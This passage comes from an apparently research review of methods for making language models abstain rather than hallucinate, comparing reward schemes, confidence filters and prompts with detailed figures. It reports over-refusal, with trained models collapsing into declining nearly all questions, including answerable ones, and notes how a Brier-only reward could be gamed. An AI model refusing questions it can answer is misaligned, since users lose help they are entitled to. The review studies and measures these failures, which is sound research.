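Larger departures from the intended threshold appear in *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Models received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. With an abstention reward of 0.8, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The paper's scores imply that Qwen3-8B abstained on only about 3% of Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, and got more than half of its answers wrong. With the same reward, Llama 3.1 8B declined about 87% of the problems in MATH500, a set of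 competition maths problems, and still got 43% of its answers wrong. The reward pushed the two models towards opposite extremes, and neither learned to separate the problems it could solve from those it could not.

### Raising the penalty for errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, keep the reward for abstaining at 0 and vary the penalty λ for a wrong answer. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying from what each person says. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut errors to below 2%, and these models declined most of the hard puzzles and few of the easy ones. At a penalty of 20 (a confidence threshold of 95%), the model declined everything.

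With a penalty of 10, training nearly ended the same way. Around step 80 the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only 10% of them. On hard puzzles it still abstained more than 95% of the time.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Without a penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 gave 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, cutting errors by almost half while lowering accuracy by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut errors to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. That is better than the penalty of 1 only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

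They also used abstention to decide when to pass a problem to another model. The most cautious model tries first, and if it abstains, the problem goes to a less cautious one, and so on down to the model trained with no penalty. This method answered 90.0% of MATH problems correctly with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote among 16 answers.

As a prompting baseline, Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 commercial and open models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each wrong answer and asked them to maximize their score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and at high penalties they scored worse than a model that declined every question. The researchers conclude that prompts cannot override training. That now looks too strong, because the models date from 2025, and Yang and Wang found that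 a stated penalty of 9 led the newer Opus 4.8 to reject every impossible disk problem. The main comparisons also lack an untrained, prompted version of the two small models. The closest substitute is the model trained with no penalty, which almost never abstained even though its prompt allowed it to.

### Why a model can stop answering altogether

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a mathematical account of the collapse. Let the model answer a question with probability σ(*v*), where *v* is an internal number that training adjusts and σ is the function from the calibration formula. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

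σ(*v*) × *m*, with *m* = *q* − λ(1 − *q*).

The gradient, which tells training how far and in which direction to move *v*, is

σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) × *m*.

The factor in front of *m* is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The push towards answering a question the model knows is about 250 times weaker in the second case, because the model almost never answers and so almost never gets the reward.

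Developers usually add a term that penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and might expect this anchor to pull it back. For the usual choice, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the old, Che and colleagues show that the gradient is

σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) × (*v* − *v*₀),

where *v*₀ is the starting value. It contains the same vanishing factor, so the anchor fails just when the model needs it.

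This does not yet explain why a model would stop answering questions it knows. Che and colleagues prove that it wouldn't if each question had its own *v*. But in a real model, questions share parameters. If answering everything loses points on average, the quickest way to raise the reward is to answer every question less often, and the model stops answering easy questions along with hard ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer watching the training curve sees steady improvement.

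GRPO can make the size of the penalty for wrong answers irrelevant when answers are rare, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 9 or 1. A lone right answer gets +2.65, so the effective threshold is 50% when answers are this rare.

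### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions, using a training mixture on which answering everything would lose points. The model's first token was a choice between answering and refusing, so they could read its probability of answering directly. In all three runs, the median probability on 500 separate questions that the model could answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

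In a control run with the reward signal removed from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that training pressure from the hard questions had made the model abstain on the easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, and then partly recovered.

Che and colleagues offer two explanations for why TruthRL did not collapse. It uses a penalty of 1, so the distortion from GRPO changes nothing, and its retrieved documents may make the average reward for answering positive. The second explanation covers only some of the results. Without documents, Llama trained with the right-or-wrong reward scored −14.5 on CRAG, so answering everything lost points, but TruthRL still answered 55% of the questions. The difference in experimental design may matter more. Che and colleagues' model has to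 choose between answering and refusing at its first token, while TruthRL's model reasons first and can abstain at the end. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested free-form refusals.

### Rewarding confidence instead

Their repair takes abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c*, and the reward is

α × *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when *c* equals the true chance of being right. The system compares *c* with a threshold only after training, when it decides whether to show the answer. Because the model always reports a number, there is no rarely chosen action whose reward signal can fade.

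The weight α on correctness has to be greater than 1. With the Brier term alone, a model that answers correctly with probability *q* and reports that confidence honestly has an expected reward of 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.5. On a question it gets right 30% of the time, it could raise its reward by always answering incorrectly and reporting zero confidence.

With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. These figures come from a probe applied at the end of the question, so the fix amounts to a confidence filter trained together with the model. The experiments did not test whether a model could learn to state such a confidence in words.

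Che and colleagues compare training methods but report no full prompting baseline. The closest result is for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, which answered 91% of its answerable questions when it had no option to abstain and 51% when it did.

### Adjusting the abstention reward during training

Zeng and colleagues keep abstention as an action and change its reward as training proceeds. Their method, UCPO, calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers from those answers alone, leaving abstentions out. An abstention then gets γ times the advantage of a right answer, where

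γ = [*P*w/(*P*u + *P*w)] × (1 − *P*u) − [*P*r/(*P*r + *P*w)] × *P*u,

and *P*r, *P*w and *P*u are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses in the group. With three right answers, three wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is 0.325, so training encourages abstention. With one right, one wrong and six abstentions, γ is about −0.34, so training discourages it. This counteracts the collapse. Zeng and colleagues skip any group that lacks either a right or a wrong answer, and they smooth γ when groups are small.

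UCPO is also meant to correct the opposite problem, in which a fixed reward suppresses abstention once a model performs well. By the paper's own formula, though, a fixed reward discourages abstention on a question exactly when the share of right answers among the attempts exceeds that reward, which is the break-even rule. UCPO drops this rule, so the developer no longer sets a threshold that reflects how serious a mistake is. Without the smoothing, UCPO's formula still rewards some abstention on a question the model gets right in nine out of ten attempts, until about 22% of responses are abstentions.

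The prompting baseline instructed the model to state its limitation rather than guess if the question involved "any uncertainty". The table gives results on two multiple-choice tests, GPQA and a corrected version of MMLU. The shares of right and wrong answers are derived from the precision and F1 scores that Zeng and colleagues report.

| Model and test | Prompt: right | Prompt: wrong | UCPO: right | UCPO: wrong |
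|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 55% | 41% | 48% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 86% | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 22% | 73% | 11% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 67% | 31% | 60% | 14% |

UCPO removed far more wrong answers than right ones on GPQA, where the prompted Llama did no better than guessing among four options. On MMLU, it removed about 6 right answers for every 5 wrong ones with Qwen. Zeng and colleagues also gave the questions on which the trained Qwen abstained to a copy trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The copy got 55% of the MMLU ones right, compared with 88% on the whole test. The trained Qwen therefore abstained on harder questions, but the copy could answer many of them.

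On multiple-choice questions from AbstentionBench that call for abstention, the prompted model abstained 13% of the time on average and the UCPO version 61%.

### Saying what is missing

An "I don't know" is more helpful if it tells the user what to supply. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) includes the example of a problem that involves finding *x*² + *y* when *y* is not defined. A good reply declines to answer and points out that *y* is missing.

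One study trained Qwen2.5-3B first on 4,600 worked examples and then with GRPO on a mixture of questions, about 30% of which had no answer. On an unanswerable question, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a separate model judges that its explanation matches a reference. On an answerable question, it receives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

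This reward targets questions that no one could answer, and it discourages the model from admitting that it can't solve a solvable one. If the model could explain the gap correctly but had no chance of solving the problem, abstaining would score better than guessing only when the question was more likely than not to be unanswerable.

The prompting baseline used five worked examples, including one with an unanswerable question. This mix had worked best in a pilot test. The table gives results on a test that Liang and colleagues built mostly from parts of AbstentionBench.

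| Model | Right on answerable | Abstains on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Also explains correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, default prompt | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 3B, five examples | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| 3B, supervised training only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| 3B, Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| 32B, default prompt | 71.9% | 11.5% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
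| 32B, five examples | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |

Five examples raised the small model's abstention on unanswerable questions by 50 points. The full training added another 9 points, along with 7 points of accuracy on answerable questions, though that accuracy is still lower than the same training achieves without unanswerable questions. The prompted 32-billion-parameter model abstained almost as often as Abstain-R1 on unanswerable questions, explained what was missing more often, and answered far more of the answerable questions correctly, so the case for training is strongest when a developer needs a small model.

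When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for needless abstention, abstention on unanswerable questions rose to 82%, but abstention on answerable ones rose to 36% and accuracy fell to 46%.

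## Comparing the methods at the same answer rate

Prompted, filtered and trained models rarely answer the same share of the questions, so the method with the fewest errors may simply have answered fewer questions.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models, a cautious one that answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bold one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), but the bold one has much higher accuracy (72% against 5%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the bold model might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

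### A point and a curve

The usual remedy in research on classifiers is to plot selective risk against coverage at every confidence threshold, which gives a curve. At a threshold of zero, a confidence filter releases every answer, so coverage is 100% and risk is the model's ordinary error rate. As the developer raises the threshold, the filter withholds the least confident answers and coverage falls. Risk also falls if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence scores than correct ones.

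The area under this curve measures a filter's overall performance, and a smaller area is better. It is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident, the three most confident and so on, up to the full set. With three right answers and one wrong one, the area is about 0.15 if the wrong answer ranks third in confidence and 0.52 if it ranks first.

A model trained to abstain usually has no adjustable threshold, so it has one coverage and one risk, which make a single point on the plot. Each wording of a prompt also gives one point. Exceptions include the model that Cheng and colleagues trained to read a confidence level in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also trains one model to follow a range of targets.

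Training can leave a model with an answer rate too low to be useful. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports on a small model trained on school maths problems with a penalty of about 9 for each error. After training, the model declined at least 99% of new problems, including every one that it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

The trained model has a single answer rate, while the filter's rate depends on its confidence threshold. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the filter release its most confident answers until it has answered as many questions as the trained model, then compare the two error rates. This sets the threshold using the filter's scores on the test questions, though not the grades. A developer would have to fix the threshold in advance, so the actual answer rate would differ slightly from the intended one.

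### Better answers or better abstentions

At the same coverage, a method can have a lower risk because it gives better answers or because it withholds more of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by following each question from the starting model to the finished system:

errors after = errors before − (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) − wrong answers withheld.

Dividing by the number of questions answered gives

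*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*dis.

Here *c* is coverage, *r*(*c*) is selective risk at that coverage, and *r*₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*ans is answering ability, the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*dis is distinguishing ability, the share of unanswered questions that the starting model got wrong. If two methods start from the same model and have the same coverage, only *G*ans and *G*dis can differ between them.

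Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, and a filter then cuts the number answered to 70. It withholds 24 wrong answers and 6 right ones, so *G*dis is 24/30, or 80%. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 22.9%. The formula gives the same result:

0.40/0.70 − 0 − (0.30/0.70) × 0.80 = 0.229.

Suppose a trained model also answers 70 questions and abstains equally well, but training has corrected a net 4 of the answers it gives. It makes 12 errors, a risk of 17.1%, and *G*ans is 4/70, or 5.7%. To reach 12 errors without changing any answers, the filter would have to withhold 28 wrong answers and only 2 right ones.

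The example is close to a real case, in which Qwen2.5 7B got about 40% of TriviaQA questions wrong before any training. After training with TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues that scores right answers, abstentions and errors separately, it answered 73% of the questions with a risk of 16.2%. A filter using semantic entropy on the untrained model had a risk of 22.1% at the same coverage. The untrained model had been wrong on 86.2% of the questions that the trained model declined and 86.8% of those that the filter withheld, so the two were almost equally good at choosing what to withhold. The trained model's risk was lower because it was more accurate on the questions it answered.

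The weight on distinguishing ability, (1 − *c*)/*c*, is about 0.4 when a system answers 70% of the questions and 4 when it answers 20%, so at low coverage a tiny difference in distinguishing ability can determine which method has the lower risk. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B answered only 20% of the questions after TruthRL training. Its distinguishing ability was 89%, against 90% for semantic entropy on the untrained model. This one-point difference added about 4 points of risk, which outweighed a 1.2-point gain in answering ability, so TruthRL had the higher risk (31.5% against 28.5%).

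Distinguishing ability also depends on how often the starting model is wrong. Withholding answers at random scores 40% if the model gets 40% of questions wrong, and 80% if it gets 80% wrong. The measure is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same model and questions, but not across datasets. It also uses the starting model's answers, so declining a question that the trained model has since learned to answer still counts as a good abstention.

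### Training for accuracy and then filtering

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, and the models had no documents to consult. They trained a separate copy of each model for each dataset, using 5,000 or 10,000 questions, and tested it on 3,610 to 11,313 other questions from the same dataset.

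Across the nine combinations, distinguishing ability averaged 84.29% for TruthRL and 84.64% for semantic entropy on the untrained model. Semantic entropy was slightly ahead in six of the nine. A researcher who compared TruthRL only with mean log-probability, the weakest score, would have credited abstention training with an ability that semantic entropy matches without training. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in all nine cases and averaged 5.07%.

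This gain makes sense because TruthRL rewards correct answers as well as abstentions. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether ordinary training for accuracy would bring the same benefit. Their method, TAPS (train for accuracy, then post-hoc select), uses the same kind of reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A confidence filter decides which answers to release, and the model itself never learns to say "I don't know".

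The table shows selective risk averaged over the nine combinations. In each row, the filters are set to the same coverage as the abstention-trained models. The TruthRL row averages three versions that differ in the reward for abstaining.

| Matched to the coverage of | Abstention training | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Untrained model, probe | Accuracy training, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, probe |
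|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning, which fine-tunes on answers marked "sure" or "unsure", and UCPO, which adjusts the abstention reward during training, did worse than a filter on a model with no extra training. Only TruthRL beat the filters on the untrained model, by about 4 points. Accuracy training with a probe had the lowest average risk in every row, beating R-Tuning by about 8 points, UCPO by about 9 and TruthRL by about 1.5.

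The lead over TruthRL comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where accuracy training with a probe had a lower risk in all nine comparisons, by 5 points on average. On the other two models, it had a lower risk in 8 of 18 comparisons and its average risk was 0.3 points higher, which is a tie. Zhang and colleagues find the Qwen3-8B result promising because reasoning models are becoming more common, but one reasoning model isn't enough to show that reasoning is the cause. TruthRL also improved Qwen3-8B's answers less than those of the other two models.

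The more persuasive argument for a filter is that it gives developers control. Even if accuracy training and a probe only match the best form of abstention training, a developer can still move the threshold afterwards, which isn't possible with TruthRL.

The filter alone cut risk substantially. Accuracy training lowered risk further in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same filter on the untrained model, by 3.55 points on average, and raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting. Better answers often made up for a worse confidence score. The area under the risk–coverage curve shrank in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and score, many of which had a lower AUROC after training.

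Work on questions about images also supports this order of steps. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) starts with a model fine-tuned to answer better, then adds abstention using an existing score of how answerable each question is. On new images, both settings chosen in advance increased correct abstentions without losing any correct answers.

A developer can also add a filter to a model that already abstains. Zhang and colleagues did this by fitting a probe to the questions that the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B chose to answer. On TriviaQA, the combination performed about as well as TAPS at every coverage they could compare. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination sometimes did better at low coverage, while TAPS did better near the trained model's own coverage. The filter can only remove answers, so the combination cannot answer more questions than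 TruthRL alone.

The language model that graded the answers was different from the one that supplied rewards during training, so a trained model could not raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the grader it was trained on. The researchers checked 300 grades by hand and agreed with 91%. Nearly all the errors were correct answers marked wrong, so the reported risks are probably a little high. These errors were about as common for the untrained model as for the two trained ones, so the comparison between methods should hold.

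The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and every question had a short factual answer. Zhang and colleagues say that larger models, questions with retrieved documents and tasks where a model acts as an agent remain to be tested. They also did not include a prompted version of the untrained model.

### A prompt, training and filters on one model

Terven and colleagues did include a prompt. They compared it with four versions of reinforcement learning and several filters, all starting from Qwen3-14B, and tested them on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t* and an abstention earns nothing. They call the average score utility, and for a single threshold it works out as

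utility = coverage × (1 − risk − *t*).

A method therefore scores above zero only if the share of its answers that are correct exceeds the threshold. A model that always abstains scores zero.

The prompt instructed the model to answer only if its probability of being correct was above the threshold and otherwise to reply "IDK", and it included two worked examples. The four trained versions used the same prompt and were trained on 504 questions, with the score above as the reward. They differed in how many sampled responses were compared at a time during training, whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three, and whether the reward used the threshold in the prompt or always used 0.75.

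The table averages results over two thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85. For the trained methods, it also averages over three training runs. Utility is in points per 100 questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: utility | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk | NQ-Open: utility | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with threshold | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
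| RL, groups of 4, one threshold | −0.9 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.8 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| RL, groups of 8, one threshold | −0.1 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.6 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| RL, groups of 8, three thresholds | +0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| RL, as above but fixed reward | −2.7 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Raw P(True) filter | −7.5 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −22.9 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | +2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
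| Filter trained on graded answers | +4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

The prompt did worst. Per 100 TriviaQA questions, it gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones, whereas even the raw filter gave 46 right and 25 wrong. The filter was therefore better at any penalty for errors, even without matching answer rates. Formatting may explain a small part of the gap, because a filter discards empty or cut-off answers, while the prompted model's count as errors.

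All four trained versions had a much lower risk than the prompt, so training did more than make the model decline at random. But they did not beat the filters. The version with groups of eight and one threshold answered almost exactly as many TriviaQA questions as the trained filter, but 26% of its answers were wrong, compared with 14.5% of the filter's. On a smaller set of 200 questions, with a threshold of 0.60, the fixed-reward version, the calibrated filter and the trained filter each answered about 46%, with risks of 32%, 23% and 16% respectively.

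This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose TruthRL models beat filters applied to the untrained model. The difference in training is probably the main reason. Terven and colleagues trained each version on 504 questions, a tenth or less of what Zhang and colleagues used, and graded answers by matching text instead of using a language model. Their result reflects the small training set more than the limits of reinforcement learning.

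Three of the five statistical comparisons planned in advance were between versions of reinforcement learning, and all three were inconclusive. The largest difference, between the reward that followed the prompt's threshold and the fixed reward, averaged 3.6 points per 100 questions, but the three training runs gave +5.1, +7.5 and −1.9, and the 99% interval ran from −2.2 to +8.4. The trained filter's advantage over the calibrated filter was half as large, at 1.8 points, but it was more consistent. The three runs gave +1.9, +2.0 and +1.6, and the interval ran from 1.0 to 2.6. The variation between training runs is also a reason to be cautious about gaps of a point or two between trained models in other studies. None of the five comparisons tested reinforcement learning directly against the prompt or a filter.

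Terven and colleagues point to a problem with their reward. Their training scores each response by its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group. At a threshold of 0.65, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At 0.85, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. The difference is 1 in both cases, so if every response in the group is an answer, the training signal is the same at any threshold. The model can learn how heavily errors are penalized only from groups that include at least one abstention. Terven and colleagues do not claim that this explains why their runs varied. Che and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which a model that almost always abstains gets hardly any signal to answer.

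On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The filters were at a disadvantage because Terven and colleagues had fitted them only to TriviaQA. Text matching had also marked some correct answers wrong. After they corrected the grades they had reviewed by hand, the trained filter's score rose from −1.2 to −0.4, and its uncertainty interval included zero. The trained filter was also quick to train. Its three training runs took 1.9 hours on one machine, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours.

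### What the user loses

Comparing methods at matched coverage shows which one is better at withholding wrong answers, but not whether the withholding is worthwhile. That depends heavily on how often the model was wrong without it. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tests a prompting method called chain-of-self-questioning on tasks where ordinary step-by-step reasoning got only about 13% of questions wrong. The version with the highest accuracy on the questions it answered abstained on 12.3% of all questions. The ordinary prompt had got 31.3% of those wrong, more than twice the share expected from random abstention. Even so, per 100 questions the method gave up about 8 right answers to avoid about 4 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

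This drawback can be much larger for models trained to abstain. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a test built from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. It has 700 questions answerable from the wiki as of the end of March 2025 and 300 about features documented there only later, such as copper horse armor. A search step gives the model five passages from the older wiki, and the model may also use its own knowledge. On the 300 later questions, it should say that it doesn't have the answer. Denying that the feature exists does not count as a correct abstention.

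They tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain, along with the original Qwen2.5 models. Two were Trust-Align models, trained on pairs of better and worse replies to answer only from the documents they receive. The third was Abstain-R1, which Zhai, Liang and Kang trained to say what information is missing. The attempt rates for the two original models in the table follow from their reported accuracies.

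| Model | Abstains on unanswerable | Attempts answerable | Accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |

Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly far more often than the original model, but it attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell by more than half. Missing passages explain little of this, because the search step found the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions. A model that relied only on the retrieved passages would have had reason to decline about 9% of these questions, but Trust-Align 3B declined 56%.

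Trust-Align 3B declined 395 answerable questions, and the original model answered 43.2% of them correctly. The original model's overall accuracy implies that it scored about 57% on the other 305. The questions Trust-Align 3B answered were therefore somewhat easier, but it scored only 52.2% on them. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the same comparison gives about 65% for the original model and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. Trust-Align training made the answers slightly worse, whereas TruthRL's advantage in Zhang and colleagues' tests came from better answers.

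Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved these models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining already seen in 27 other models, without improving on it. That is a little harsh on such small models. If the original 3-billion-parameter model had declined questions at random until it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, it would have abstained on about 71% of the unanswerable ones, whereas Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89%. The trade-off comes mostly from much larger models, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which with its reasoning off abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

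The test conditions also differ from those in which the fine-tuned models were trained. Trust-Align is meant to train a model to ignore its own knowledge, but this test allows models to use theirs, and Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents. All the questions concern one game, and language models wrote the questions and graded the replies. The grader that labeled replies as abstentions, denials or answers matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70.

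Abstain-R1 lost much less usefulness than the Trust-Align models, but much of its gain came from its prompt. Zhai and colleagues trained it with a particular template. When Thakur and colleagues gave the same template to the original Qwen2.5 3B, without any of that training, the model's abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 35.7% to 75.7%, and it attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. The training raised correct abstention by a further 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3 points.

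## Changing how cautious the system is

Different uses of the same model need different thresholds for answering, but a model trained to abstain usually has one answer rate. Wei and colleagues found that retraining with a different reward had only a weak effect. A developer can instead write a threshold or penalty into the prompt, train one model to follow whatever number the prompt contains, or adjust the threshold of a confidence filter without changing the model.

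The prompt is the most convenient place to put the threshold, because the threshold could then change with every question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing, keeps that proposal and now states the threshold as the credit that an abstention earns.

### What obeying a threshold takes

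In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon tested this proposal on four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 versions. The test used 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure facts. After each question, the prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a threshold *t*, and added that an abstention earned *t* points.

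Moon argues that a model benefits from obeying such a rule only if it has abstaining available as a reply, compares the threshold with a probability of being correct, and has a usable estimate of that probability. An instruction that names the abstention reply helps only with the first condition, but it can raise the abstention rate a great deal by itself. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the threshold.

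### The wording and the number

At a threshold of 0.75, the rule alone produced a mean abstention rate of 20%. Adding one line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", raised it to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which increases the implied penalty for an error ninefold, lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

The table shows the average abstention rate of the 12 versions on 500 of the questions, along with the rates of some individual models. Three of those models come from a wider set that Moon tested.

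| Model | No rule | Rule, 0.5 | Rule, 0.9 | Extra line only | Line and rule, 0.5 | Line and rule, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 versions | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, as released | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, as released | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 53% | 59% | 53% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |
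| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 40% | 37% | 90% | 97% | 98% |

With the extra line, raising the threshold changed abstention little even in models with plenty of room to abstain more. Four models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, and none of their rates changed by more than 3.4 points as the threshold rose. A lack of room could explain a small change in a model that already abstains on 93% of questions, but not in these four. Without the line, average abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

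Other changes of wording had much larger effects than changing the number did. Two paraphrases of the 0.75 rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted "I don't know" without stating a threshold gave 55%.

Moon also checked each question separately across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. A model that puts its chance of being right at 60% should answer at 0.5 and decline at every higher threshold. Even if its estimate is wrong, it should never decline at one threshold and then answer at a higher one, so the check requires only the model's decisions and not the correct answers. On average, 13.5% of questions failed the check, and the figure for the released OLMo 3 was 40.1%. The threshold in the prompt could in principle have changed the model's estimate, and some reversals may be noise, but a 40% failure rate is hard to reconcile with any stable rule.

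Very few decisions reversed with the extra line. This is weak evidence, since a model that always abstains would also pass. The flat abstention rate would make sense if the models rated nearly all their answers below 50%, which is plausible for some of them. The released OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, and when told never to abstain, it got only 32% of those 483 right.

With the extra line in the prompt, the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions but got 81% to 84% of those right, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. Using P(True) to choose the same number of questions was not clearly more accurate. The models could therefore identify some of the questions they knew, but they did not answer more of them when the prompt lowered the threshold for answering.

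Under the plain rule, it is harder to tell how well the models chose when to abstain. At the same answer rate, they withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than P(True) did, but the gap ranged from −29 to +19 across the 12 versions and changed a lot with the grader. Many replies counted as abstentions gave no answer, without saying "I don't know." Moon treats this comparison as fragile, which seems right.

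### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model might ignore a threshold because it has no probability to compare it with. To test this, Moon showed each model its own earlier answers to 50 questions and stated the chance, from 20% to 95%, that each was correct. The prompt then gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

If the stated chance is 70%, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. If it is 40%, the model should abstain at both, and if it is 95%, it should answer at both. Moon measured how far the probability of answering fell between the two thresholds in cases where the correct action differs between them, then subtracted the fall in the other cases. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means the model follows the rule perfectly and 0 means it ignores the threshold.

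The scale is a little harsh, because a model that switched at exactly the right thresholds, but gradually, could score only 0.22. The released OLMo 3 scored 0.093. The stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain rose from 55% to 68% as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9, about a third of the required increase. Tulu 3 moved slightly in the wrong direction.

Two bigger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. They did no better in practice. With the extra line, their abstention on their own answers rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points between 0.5 and 0.9. Comparing two written numbers is evidently easier for them than comparing one number with their own uncertainty.

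### Larger models and stated stakes

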